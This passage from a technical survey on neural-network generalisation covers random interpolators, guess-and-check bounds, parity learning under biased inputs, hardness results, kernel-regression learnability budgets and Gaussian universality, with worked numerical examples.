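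Images of zeros and ones differ in many pixels at once, so they are probably closer to the strong-signal case. The two papers also judge the typical interpolator by different standards. Theisen and colleagues call it good because it is far better than the worst one, while Chen and El Alaoui call it poor because it is worse than a trained one.

### Guessing until the data fit

For networks with several layers, researchers can rarely calculate the typical error exactly, but Buzaglo and colleagues found a simple upper limit on it. They consider *guess and check*, which draws random weights until the network fits every training example. This is equivalent to drawing once from the weight settings that fit all the training data, in proportion to their probability under the random draw.

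Let p be the probability that a random network computes the target function exactly.

1. Imagine writing down the whole sequence of random networks before seeing any data. On average, the first one that matches the target appears after 1/p draws.
2. That network fits any training set, so guess and check stops there at the latest. The network it returns is therefore on a list of about 1/p networks that was fixed in advance.
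3. A network with an error above ε fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The expected number of such networks on the list that fit the data is therefore below e^(−εn)/p.
4. This number becomes small once εn exceeds ln(1/p), so the error of the returned network is at most about ln(1/p)/n.

Suppose p = 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ and n = 50,000. Then ln(1/p) is 5,000 × 0.693, or about 3,466, and the limit on the error is 6.9 percent. The precise theorem adds a term for the confidence level, which makes almost no difference here. The list would contain about 10¹⁵⁰⁵ networks, so nobody could run the procedure, but the limit still applies to a random interpolator.

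The theorem also limits the share of bad interpolators for a single training set. In this example, with overwhelming probability over the choice of training set, fewer than one interpolator in 10³⁸ has an error of 8 percent or more.

The argument resembles the PAC-Bayes bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues, which uses the probability that a random network fits the training labels. That probability is hard to calculate for a large network. Buzaglo and colleagues instead give a lower limit on p, based on the size of the smallest network that could compute the target.

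### Why redundant weights help

Suppose a small "teacher" network computes the target, and the "student" is a wider network with the same number of layers. The student can copy the teacher with a few of its units and switch off the rest. In a two-layer network, setting a unit's outgoing weight to zero switches it off. Its incoming weights can then take any value without changing the function the network computes.

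For example, suppose both networks have 150 inputs and each weight takes one of four values, including zero. The teacher has 10 hidden units and the student has 1,000. The student matches the teacher if 150 × 10 incoming weights and all 1,000 outgoing weights have the right values. These 2,500 weights take 2 bits each, so p is at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, the value we used above. If all 151,000 of the student's weights had to be right, p would be only 2⁻³⁰²⁰⁰⁰, and the limit on the error would be a useless 419 percent.

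Doubling the student's width to 2,000 units adds 1,000 outgoing weights that have to be right, and raises the limit from 6.9 to 9.7 percent. In deeper networks, the same extra width adds even more parameters that have to be right, unless each unit also has an adjustable scale. Setting the scale to zero switches off the whole unit, so the number of these parameters again grows only in proportion to the number of units.

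The guarantee depends on the target as well as the network. No small network computes a patternless target, so p is tiny and the limit is far above 100 percent. The argument also gives no useful limit for Chen and El Alaoui's linear classifiers, because the teacher is as large as the student. With 3,000 weights of 2 bits each and 300 examples, the limit would be nearly 1,400 percent.

Nobody knows how small a network could classify photographs correctly. Buzaglo and colleagues worked backwards from the test error of ResNet50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. Their bound would account for an error of 25 percent if a network about a twentieth as wide in every layer, with about 159,000 weights, computed the target exactly. Such a network could still compute very complex functions, but every known network, whatever its size, makes some errors on new images, even on MNIST. If a small enough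 network could classify real images without error, typical networks that fit the training data would generalise, but the existence of such a network remains an assumption.

### Noisy labels and continuous weights

If some training labels are wrong, an interpolator has to fit those too, which no small teacher does. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to this case by showing that a network can combine a copy of the teacher with a second part that memorises the wrong labels. The second part needs few enough weights that a random network still has a reasonable probability of taking this form.

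When noise flips each label independently with probability η, the expected error of a random interpolator approaches 2η(1 − η) as the training set grows. With 10 percent of labels flipped, this is 18 percent, which is also how often two independent noisy copies of a label disagree. This error is measured against new labels that are also noisy, so even the teacher would have an error of 10 percent. Measured against the true labels, the random interpolator is wrong about 10 percent of the time. If the noise depends on the input in some arbitrary way, the guarantee is weaker, at about 28 percent. Researchers call this *tempered overfitting*, because the noise does some harm but doesn't ruin the predictions.

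The theorem applies to networks with binary inputs, weights of 0 or 1, and at least 16 layers. The number of examples must exceed the fourth power of the number of units in the teacher, but be small enough that inputs rarely repeat. For a teacher with 30 units, the minimum is 810,000 examples even before constants and logarithmic factors. The student may have more weights than there are examples, but it must have far fewer units than examples. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that the required depth and width may be impractical for real datasets.

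The counting argument fails for continuous weights because the probability of drawing any exact value is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solve this for ReLU networks of any depth by letting each copied weight vary within a small interval around the teacher's value. They give the extra units strongly negative biases, so that these units output zero, and leave many of the other weights free. The resulting set of weight settings has positive volume, and every setting in it produces nearly the same function as the teacher.

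For a teacher of width w and depth d and a student of width W and depth D, the share of predictions that miss the true value by more than a chosen tolerance is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the teacher has width 10 and depth 2 and the student has width 1,000 and depth 10, then wdWD is 200,000, while the student has about 9 million weights. The bound includes the factor d because small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer, but this factor can be much smaller if the teacher is stable.

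Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt m of the labels by a limited amount, which changes their limit on the error to about W(wD + m)d/n. If a fixed share of the labels is corrupt, the limit is at least W times that share. For a network 1,000 units wide, the limit is informative only if far fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. Harel and colleagues' result for noisy labels is much stronger but covers a much narrower class of networks.

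### Comparing sampled and trained networks

None of these theorems shows that gradient training finds typical interpolators. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that, apart from the loss, what training finds depends mainly on how much of weight space each kind of solution occupies. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites experiments that support it, in which researchers trained networks on correct examples together with extra mislabelled ones. The resulting networks fitted the correct examples but generalised badly, and they occupied a much smaller volume than the solutions that ordinary training finds.

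A more direct test is to compare sampled networks with trained ones. Chiang and colleagues ran guess and check on small image tasks and found that the sampled networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison in 2024 and reached the opposite conclusion, particularly for wide networks. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues initialised the networks and normalised the loss.

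Peleg and Hein used two classes and at most 32 training examples, because guess and check quickly becomes too slow with more. If the labels were random, a guess would fit all 32 about once in four billion attempts, and each further example would double the number of attempts needed. Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit by using a method from molecular simulation to estimate how common each level of performance is among networks with a low training loss. They used larger training sets and found that, in many tasks, the most common level matched or exceeded that of trained networks. In one example, this stopped being true once the network was wide enough.

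Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement. They studied networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1, using an algorithm that changes a few weights at a time. It steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often, so it also reaches rare ones, and it calculates how common each combination is from how strongly it has to steer. Some runs took more than three weeks. The table shows test accuracy for their smallest network, with about 76,000 weights.

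| Training images | MNIST, typical interpolator | MNIST, gradient descent | FashionMNIST, typical interpolator | FashionMNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of gradient descent fell from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27 to 9 points on FashionMNIST. A deeper network and a wider one showed broadly the same trend, though not at every step. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the training set grows.

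The trend is less clear if we compare error rates. With 30 MNIST images, the typical interpolator made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained network, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On FashionMNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. A gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both accuracies approach 100 percent, so the MNIST results don't show that the two methods are becoming equivalent. In Mingard's comparison with 10,000 MNIST images, the average errors were close, which suggests that the error rates may nearly converge on larger datasets. But that comparison used a Gaussian process in place of sampled networks.

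### When gradient descent is necessary

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check can generalise worse than gradient descent. Their task is to recover a matrix (a table of numbers) from measurements that are each a weighted sum of its entries. In their experiments, they used 15 measurements of a matrix with 25 entries, so infinitely many matrices fitted the data. The target matrix had *rank one*, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The learner represents the matrix as a product of several weight matrices, much like a network with several layers.

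Alexander and colleagues proved that as the layers become wider, guess and check ends up no better than drawing weights at random and ignoring the data. In a very wide product of random matrices, the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so measuring some combinations of entries gives no information about the others. Gradient descent from small starting weights still recovers the target. An earlier theorem guarantees this for two layers without an activation function, under a condition on the measurements.

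Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so in a deep enough network nearly all the solutions that fit the data are close to the target. Alexander and colleagues proved this, but had to rescale the weights to keep the product at a constant size. In their experiments, guess and check improved with depth and got worse with width. Gradient descent did well throughout, though it was less accurate with one of the three activation functions they tried.

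The harm from width is consistent with Buzaglo and colleagues' bound, which weakens as the student gets wider. But width may not harm image networks in the same way. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, the typical interpolator was more accurate in the wider network than in the base network in nearly every case. The benefit of depth also depends on the target. A bias towards rank-one matrices helps because the target has rank one, but it would help little if the target's rows were unrelated.

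## Whether inputs, labels or their fit to the network decide what is learnable

A task may be learnable because of its inputs, because of its labels, or because both suit the network, and most experiments on real data don't separate these explanations. For example, replacing photographs with noise changes the inputs but also removes their connection to the labels.

### Learning real data and learning noise

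After experiments showed that networks can fit random labels, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* whether networks fit real data in the same way. They trained two-layer networks on MNIST and small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using three versions of each dataset: the original, one with random labels, and one with Gaussian noise in place of the images.

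If a network only memorised its training data, no example should be easier to learn than any other. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one pass over the data from each of 100 random starting points, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it classified many examples correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time. With noise images, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would produce. With real images, they varied by more than chance even when the labels were random.

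Inputs and labels are unrelated in both altered versions, so the difference between those two must come from the inputs. In another test, on 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits, the researchers measured how strongly the later loss depended on each training example. A few real digits had most of the influence, while almost every noise image had a large influence. Real digits and noise still behaved differently when each example had its own class and the labels therefore didn't indicate which images belonged together. Structure in the inputs therefore affects how a network memorises, although it doesn't produce generalisation by itself.

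Arpit and colleagues also randomised between 20 and 80 percent of the labels. Accuracy on clean images peaked before the network had fitted the wrong labels, and then fell. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes this order to the gradients. Examples that share a pattern push the weights in the same direction, while the pushes from wrongly labelled examples conflict and largely cancel out. The survey also reports Maennel and colleagues' finding that early training aligns a network's weights with the main directions of variation in the inputs, even when all the labels are random.

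Briesch and colleagues did the reverse experiment, changing the labels while keeping the inputs fixed. Their inputs were all strings of 11 or 15 bits, and the label was whether the first two bits agree, which value is in the majority, or the parity of the whole string. For each rule, test error rose as they randomised more of the labels, so the labels were responsible for the increase.

Arpit and colleagues conclude that memorisation and generalisation depend on the data as well as on the network and its training. This is surely right, but "the data" includes both inputs and labels, and an example that is easy for one network may be hard for another.

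### Parity with fair and biased bits

With parity, we can change the inputs without changing the rule that labels them. Each input has n bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label y is the product of k chosen bits. The learner is not given the positions of these k bits.

Suppose the bits are independent and each has mean μ. Fair bits have μ = 0. A simple way to look for the relevant bits is to measure each bit's covariance with the label.

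1. The average of y is μᵏ, because the bits are independent.
2. Multiplying y by a relevant bit cancels that bit, since its square is 1, and leaves the product of the other k − 1. The average of this product is μᵏ⁻¹.
3. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which is μᵏ⁻¹ − μ × μᵏ = μᵏ⁻¹(1 − μ²).
4. An irrelevant bit is independent of y, so its covariance with the label is zero.

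With k = 3 and μ = 0.5, so that each bit is +1 three times out of four, the covariance between each relevant bit and the label is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. With 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, the sampling noise in each covariance is about 0.027, so the covariance for a relevant bit is about seven times the noise. The learner can therefore identify the three relevant bits, ignore the other 97, and fill in a table with one entry for each of the eight combinations of those three bits.

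With fair bits, the covariance is zero for every bit, and products of two bits are uninformative too. About 30 examples are still usually enough to rule out all but one of the 161,700 possible sets of three bits, because a wrong set agrees with a random example only half the time. But nothing indicates which sets to try first, and with ten relevant bits there are about 17 trillion sets.

Biased bits also help less as k grows. With k = 10 and μ = 0.5, the covariance is only about 0.0015, and reducing the sampling noise to that level takes about 350,000 examples.

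A learner that solves linear equations can solve the fair-bit problem easily. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) notes that each example gives one linear equation (modulo 2) for the unknown set of relevant bits. Slightly more than n examples are enough to find this set, however large k is. The same paper proves that parities are hard for neural networks to learn under several restricted or noisy forms of gradient descent.

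The equations are useful only if the labels are reliable. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), researchers believe that with even a very small amount of label noise, any algorithm needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k. Without noise, however, parity on fair bits is hard for some learners and easy for others, so its difficulty depends on the learner as well as on the inputs and labels.

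### Theorems on inputs that reveal the relevant bits

Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent can learn parities under a suitable input distribution. In half of their examples, all bits are fair and independent. In the other half, the k relevant bits are either all +1 or all −1. Every bit still has mean zero. But because k is odd, the label equals the relevant bits' common value when they agree, which gives each relevant bit a covariance of 1/2 with the label.

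In the proof, the first gradient step on a two-layer network makes the weights on the relevant bits large and leaves the others small, so some hidden units depend almost entirely on the sum of the relevant bits. This sum determines how many of those bits are −1, and therefore the parity. The second layer then only has to combine these units correctly.

No method with a fixed set of features can learn these parities efficiently. Daniely and Malach proved that for any N fixed features and any limit B on the size of the weights, the method fails on some parity in the family unless √N × B is at least roughly 2ᵏ, where k is the number of relevant bits. For 20 relevant bits, that is about a million. Both methods receive the same inputs, but only the network can adapt its features to them.

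The guarantee is asymptotic and requires k to be at most about the tenth root of n, so k = 3 needs inputs of at least roughly 59,000 bits, ignoring constants. The relevant bits can also be identified without any labels, because they are the only ones that correlate with one another. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) adds that this distribution is especially favourable, since some units are already good enough after one step.

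*Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) uses an input distribution that doesn't depend on the target. It mixes fair bits with bits that all have mean 1/2, whether relevant or not. A linear predictor then does slightly better than guessing, and gradient descent uses this advantage to find the relevant bits and reach zero error. However, the model has a built-in component that outputs the parity of whichever bits have large weights, so it isn't an ordinary network.

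Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions*, extended the idea from parity to every function that depends on k of the d input bits. Each input bit gets its own random mean between −η and η. They proved that, with high probability, every relevant bit then has a noticeable covariance with the label. An ordinary two-layer network, trained one layer at a time, can learn the function from about d² examples. With fair bits, the hardest of these functions need about dᵏ⁻¹. If six of 100 bits are relevant, the requirement is 10,000 examples instead of 10 billion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The constants matter because they grow exponentially with k.

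In one experiment, all the layers of a network were trained together on a sum of three terms: one bit, a product of three bits and a product of six. With fair bits, the error fell quickly at first, as the network learned the single bit, and then plateaued. The plateau shrank as the bits' random biases grew, and finally disappeared.

The biases must be random, and the target must be fixed before they are drawn. For every fixed choice of means, some function of k bits remains hard. If all the means are 1/2, for example, one such function is the product of (x − 1/2) over the relevant bits. Each factor has mean zero, so again no single bit has any covariance with the label. Biased inputs therefore don't make every target easy to learn, but they do make a target easy if it wasn't chosen with those exact biases in mind. It seems reasonable to assume this about targets in natural data.

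Random biases may not help with more complex targets. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) shows, under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can learn all two-layer networks with n^ε hidden units, for any fixed ε above zero, on a certain distribution of independent biased bits. Unlike Cornacchia and colleagues' theorem, this result does not fix the number of relevant bits.

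### Well-behaved inputs or targets alone are not enough

These theorems concern particular inputs and targets. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, asked whether a general assumption about the inputs alone or the targets alone could guarantee that gradient methods succeed. Two results suggest that neither could.

Shamir proved that for any target network in a well-behaved class, no polynomial-time algorithm of a certain type succeeds on every input distribution. Each target is a small network that adds up the outputs of several ReLU units and clips the total to lie between 0 and 1. The number of units must grow with the number of inputs, however slowly, and their weight vectors must be linearly independent and not too long. The proof assumes that it is hard to show that certain random logical formulas have no solution.

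The theorem has to restrict which algorithms it covers, because a program that always outputs the fixed target would succeed without learning anything. Shamir considers *linearly invariant* algorithms, whose predictions on the training examples stay the same when all the inputs undergo the same invertible linear transformation. For these algorithms, changing the target's weights is equivalent to transforming the inputs, so one that could learn a single target on all input distributions could learn every target of this form, including the hardest. The theorem covers gradient descent on inputs that have first been *whitened*, or rescaled so that all directions vary equally, which is a common step in practice. It doesn't directly cover plain gradient descent, which is invariant only to rotations.

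The other result fixes well-behaved inputs, such as Gaussian ones, and uses a target that varies periodically along one hidden direction. Here Shamir needs no assumption about computational hardness. If the target goes through many cycles within the range of the inputs and the inputs have many dimensions, the gradient at any given setting of the weights is almost the same for nearly all hidden directions. The differences shrink exponentially, and rounding errors soon hide them. Gradient descent then returns the same function whatever the hidden direction is, unless it runs for an exponentially long time. This holds for networks of any size or design, although a small two-layer network could represent the target.

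Later work strengthened both results. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2017) proves a similar hardness result for a wide class of bell-shaped and other log-concave input distributions. The result holds for any loss function and any variant of gradient descent. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that, without any assumption about the inputs, even very strong assumptions about the target network's weights do not make learning efficient.

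Cornacchia and colleagues also proved that if Gaussian inputs get a random shift, almost any target that depends on one hidden direction becomes about as easy to learn as a linear function. Their constants depend on how fast the target changes, so the shift helps only if the target is also fairly smooth. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with Shamir's result on periodic targets. Suppose the label is cos(2πz), where z is the position along the hidden direction and has a standard deviation of 1. Whatever the shift, the covariance between z and the label is at most 2πe^(−2π²), or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. Detecting it would take on the order of 10¹⁵ examples.

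### Kernel regression as a solvable case

Shamir's results show that we need assumptions about inputs and targets together, but not what those assumptions should be. For *kernel regression*, researchers can calculate them. This method predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training input, as measured by a *kernel* K(x, x′). If training hardly changes the features of a very wide network, the network behaves like kernel regression with a kernel that depends on the network's design. *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021) reports that the approximation is often good for networks only a few hundred units wide.

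Every kernel has a set of basis functions on a given input distribution. A function φ belongs to the set if the average of K(x, x′)φ(x′) over inputs x′ from that distribution equals φ(x) multiplied by a constant λ. The functions with the largest λ give similar values to inputs that the kernel treats as similar. Because the average depends on both the kernel and the input distribution, the network and the inputs jointly determine the basis. We use the labels only when we write the target as a weighted sum of the basis functions.

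Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the expected error of kernel regression from the kernel's eigenvalues λ and the target's variance in each eigenfunction. Kernel regression learns the eigenfunctions with the largest λ first, so it needs few examples if most of the target's variance is in those functions. Canatar et al. call this concentration of variance *task-model alignment*.

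They compared two tasks from MNIST, telling 0 from 1 and telling 8 from 9, using the kernel of a wide two-layer network. The values of λ were very similar for the two tasks, so the kernel favoured some basis functions over others to much the same degree in both. But the labels for 0 and 1 were more concentrated in the leading basis functions, and the error on that task fell faster, as the formula predicted. Telling 0 from 1 is therefore easier because of how the labels align with that kernel on those images.

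### A fixed budget of learnability

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) proved a no free lunch theorem for kernel regression that quantifies the trade-off between learning different targets. Each target is scaled so that its average square is 1. Its *learnability* is the average over all inputs of the target multiplied by the learner's prediction. For a basis function, this is 1 if the learner has fully learned it and 0 if the learner has learned none of it.

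If a learner fits its training examples exactly, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions provably add up to the number of examples. A penalty that prevents an exact fit makes the total smaller. A case with ten equally likely inputs and three training examples shows why.

1. Take ten targets, each of which is zero everywhere except at one input.
2. If that input is in the training set, the learner reproduces the target's value there, and the learnability is 1.
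3. If it isn't, all the training labels are zero. The learner predicts zero everywhere, and the learnability is 0.
4. Three of the ten inputs are in the training set, so the total is 3.
5. The predictions of kernel regression depend linearly on the training labels. For a linear method, this total is the same for every complete set of orthogonal functions.

The kernel therefore determines only how the three units are divided among the basis functions. Each basis function has an expected learnability of about λ/(λ + κ), where κ is set so that the learnabilities sum to three. Suppose the ten basis functions have the values of λ in the table, in units where κ = 1. The last column gives the squared error from Simon and colleagues' approximate formula.

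| λ | Number of functions | Learnability of each | Squared error if it is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 1/9 | 4 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

This kernel has a very low error on two targets, but on the other eight its error is above 1, which is worse than always predicting zero. This happens because it fits the training data from those eight with functions it is biased towards. Another kernel could have higher learnability on other functions, but only by having lower learnability on these two.

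Simon and colleagues describe their theorem as a stronger version of Wolpert's. Wolpert's averages over all possible targets, of which there are 1,024 for ten inputs and two labels. Theirs needs only ten functions, and we can choose a set that includes the target we care about, but it covers only kernel regression. In tests of trained networks with four architectures on ten inputs, the total was close to the number of examples, but this isn't a theorem.

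The budget also explains why kernels struggle with parity. When the inputs are fair bits and the kernel comes from a fully connected network, the basis functions are the parities of all sets of bits, and parities of sets of the same size have the same λ. With 100 bits, the 161,700 parities of three bits must share the budget equally. With 10,000 examples, each gets a learnability of at most 0.062, so the squared error is at least 0.88. Simon and colleagues give a similar limit for the parity of all d bits when d is odd. With 21 bits and 100,000 examples, the error is at least 0.82.

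Changing the input distribution changes how the same parity function divides into simpler and more complex parts. The table shows this division for three bits, using products of the bits after subtracting each bit's mean. These products are orthogonal for independent bits, but they are not exactly the kernel's basis functions when the bits are biased.

| Part of the three-bit parity | Fair bits | Bits with mean 0.5 |
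|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | 1.6% |
| Single bits | 0% | 14.1% |
| Products of two bits | 0% | 42.2% |
| Product of all three | 100% | 42.2% |

Kernel regression can learn the single-bit part from relatively few examples because there are only 100 single bits. Its basis is fixed, so it still has to learn the larger parts from scratch. A network that changes its features can use the single-bit part to find the relevant bits, and then learn the rest from those bits alone. This is the advantage that Daniely and Malach, and Malach and colleagues, prove in their theorems. Alignment with the initial kernel helps predict what such networks learn first, but it can greatly underestimate what they learn in the end.

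### Which claims concern the data alone

A claim about data alone should remain true when we change the learner. Some claims about inputs meet this condition, such as estimates of intrinsic dimension or of how often the same input repeats. So do the claims that uniformly random labels are unlearnable and that real labels are compressible. But none of these implies that a given network can learn a given task.

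The relation between neighbouring pixels, often given as the reason networks can learn photographs, matters only to a network whose design uses it. Suppose we shuffle the pixels in the same way in every image. The shuffled images carry the same information about the labels, but a convolutional network loses the local patterns that its filters detect. A fully connected network whose random initial weights have no preferred direction will generalise exactly as well as before, because the shuffle is a special case of a rotation of the inputs and, as Shamir points out, rotations do not affect plain gradient descent.

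In the random hierarchy model, parts of an input correlate with the label. These correlations are a property of the data, but whether they are needed depends on the learner. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed them, their deep networks failed. However, one version of the altered task amounts to parity, and a learner that solves linear equations would succeed at it. The correlations are necessary for networks that learn by gradient descent from a signal in small parts of the input, but not for learning in general.

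## Whether Gaussian or uniform inputs can stand in for real data

Many theorems about neural networks, including several on parity and on typical interpolators, assume inputs unlike photographs or text, usually lists of independent Gaussian numbers or fair bits. Researchers choose these inputs because they can then calculate averages that would be intractable for real data. Whether the theorems apply to real tasks depends on how much of the structure in real inputs affects learning.

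### Teacher networks as targets

Theories of this kind also need a target function for the network to learn. In a *teacher–student model*, a network with random weights (the teacher) labels the inputs, and another network (the student) learns from the labelled examples. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) study a student with the same architecture as the teacher. The student is given the distribution of the teacher's weights but not their values.

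A random teacher is very different from a uniformly random target. In one example, the teacher has 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, every hidden weight is +1 or −1, and all output weights are equal. 11,250 bits are therefore enough to specify the teacher completely, while the table of a function of 150 bits has about 10⁴⁵ entries. A student that has found the teacher's weights can label every new input correctly.

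This set-up favours the student, because the target comes from the student's own prior over functions. Barbier and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that networks can approximate very general classes of functions. That is true, but it doesn't make a network with random weights a good model of a real classification rule, such as the one that separates cats from dogs.

Gaussian inputs make the calculations easier because every hidden unit first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and any weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian. If the inputs all have mean 0 and variance 1, the joint distribution of a teacher unit's sum and a student unit's sum depends only on the lengths of the two weight vectors and on their *overlap*, which we get by multiplying corresponding weights and adding the products. The error of a two-layer student then depends only on these quantities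 and the output weights.

### Gaussian universality

*Gaussian universality* is the claim that a learner's error doesn't change if we replace its inputs with Gaussian inputs that have the same means and covariances. If it holds, we can ignore all higher-order statistics, such as correlations among three or more pixels.

The claim is plausible because a sum of many weakly related numbers is approximately Gaussian, whatever their individual distributions. For example, fair bits written as +1 and −1 have the same means and covariances as independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The sum of 100 such bits is close to Gaussian, so a unit that weights them all equally behaves almost identically on both kinds of input. But a unit that uses only two bits behaves differently on the two, because the sum of two bits is always −2, 0 or 2. Universality therefore depends on the target and the learner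 as well as on the inputs.

Barbier and colleagues tested universality on MNIST images shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels. A random teacher with one hidden layer labelled the images. They measured the optimal error, the error of a student that averages its predictions over all weight settings in proportion to their probability given the training data. They compared this with the theoretical value for Gaussian inputs with the same covariances as the images. The two agreed well, except when the training set was small. The theory also worked for synthetic inputs made by passing Gaussian numbers through one layer of a random network.

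They suggest that the mismatch for small training sets comes from a few directions in which the images vary far more than in the rest. The theory uses only the overall distribution of variances, which a few extreme values don't affect. "Small" is relative to the square of the number of inputs. Each image has 144 inputs, which gives 20,736, so even the full set of 60,000 images is only about 2.9 times as large.

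In a separate experiment with Gaussian inputs, the optimal error was lower when the inputs were strongly correlated than when they were independent. Independent Gaussian inputs would therefore be a poor substitute for images, even where Gaussian inputs with the same covariances as the images work well.

Because the labels came from a random teacher, the experiment doesn't show that universality holds for recognising digits. The theory for correlated inputs covers tanh units but not ReLU units. Training also may not reach the optimal error. With independent Gaussian inputs, the optimiser Adam sometimes got stuck at a higher error, and the number of steps it needed to escape grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

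### Predicting errors on real labels

In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) studied kernel regression using real labels as well as real images. The error of kernel regression depends on how the target aligns with the kernel's basis functions. Finding these functions for real data normally requires a large numerical calculation on the similarities between images. Karkada and colleagues replaced this calculation with a formula they derived for Gaussian data.

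1. Use the covariances of the images to find a set of uncorrelated directions and the variance along each. Rescale the position along direction i to have variance 1, and call it zᵢ.
2. As basis functions, take products of Hermite polynomials in these positions. The first three Hermite polynomials are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. For Gaussian data, all these products are orthogonal.
3. Calculate λ for each basis function by multiplying a constant, which depends on the kernel and the function's degree, by the variances of the directions involved. A squared position counts its variance twice.
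4. Use labelled images to estimate how much each basis function contributes to the target.
5. Put these numbers into the known formula for the error of kernel regression.

The table's example has three directions, with variances 1, 0.25 and 0.01. It uses a Gaussian kernel of width 4, for which λ falls by a factor of 16 with each extra degree.

| Basis function | Degree | λ, relative to the constant function |
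|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 0.0625 |
| z₂ | 1 | 0.0156 |
| (z₁² − 1)/√2 | 2 | 0.0039 |
| z₁z₂ | 2 | 0.00098 |
| z₃ | 1 | 0.00063 |

As the training set grows, kernel regression learns the kernel's eigenfunctions in order of decreasing eigenvalue. It therefore learns a curved pattern along the direction in which the inputs vary most before it learns a straight-line pattern along the direction in which they vary least.

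Karkada and colleagues tested the method on three image collections: house numbers, ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and over five million CIFAR-like images from a generative network. The tasks included distinguishing vehicles from animals, even numerals from odd ones, and prime numerals from composite ones. The predicted errors closely followed the measured ones as the training set grew. For artificial polynomial targets, the method also predicted how many examples were needed to reduce the squared error to 0.5, including the constant factors that most theories leave out.

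Karkada and colleagues proved the formula only for Gaussian data and in limiting cases, such as a very wide Gaussian kernel. In experiments, it failed when the kernel was too narrow. For some kernels, including those of ReLU networks, it also failed when a few directions accounted for most of the variance. To avoid this problem with real images, they made the variances more equal and scaled every image to the same length.

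The formula also became less accurate as the data became less Gaussian. It was most accurate for CIFAR-10, followed by images of house numbers, MNIST and then a table of mushroom characteristics. CIFAR-10 images are nearly Gaussian along their strongest few directions, but MNIST images aren't. This seems to conflict with Barbier and colleagues' success on MNIST. The results probably differ because each unit of a random teacher combines many directions, which hides the irregularities of any one of them, whereas Karkada and colleagues' basis functions single out individual directions.

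Besides the covariances, the method needs labelled data, and the researchers used 80,000 labelled images to estimate the target in step 4. Real images are not exactly Gaussian, so the polynomials overlap slightly, and predictions for real labels were often far off without a correction for this overlap. The results support a Gaussian description of how these kernels act on images, but the relation between images and labels must still be estimated from real data.

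Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, show that even the full input distribution does not determine how a network fits its data, because the relation between inputs and labels also matters. They scattered 512 points uniformly at random over a square and gave half of them each label. In some datasets neighbouring points mostly shared a label, and in others the labels were thoroughly mixed. When the labels were more mixed, the volume of good weight settings around a trained network's solution shrank more sharply with distance. Small MNIST images showed the same trend. Bae and Jeong did not measure test error.

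### The hidden manifold model

*Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (Goldt, Mézard and colleagues, 2019) introduced the *hidden manifold model*, a compromise between independent Gaussian inputs and real data. Each example starts as a short list of independent Gaussian numbers. A fixed matrix and a non-linear function turn it into a longer list, which is the network's input. The inputs therefore lie on a curved surface of low dimension, as images do according to the manifold hypothesis. The label depends only on the short list.

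Goldt and colleagues proved a form of Gaussian universality for this model. They used it to derive equations for the error of a two-layer network at every point in training, provided the network sees each example only once. With these equations, they could study how the network learns increasingly complex functions, and how its error depends on its size, the learning rate and the dimension of the surface.

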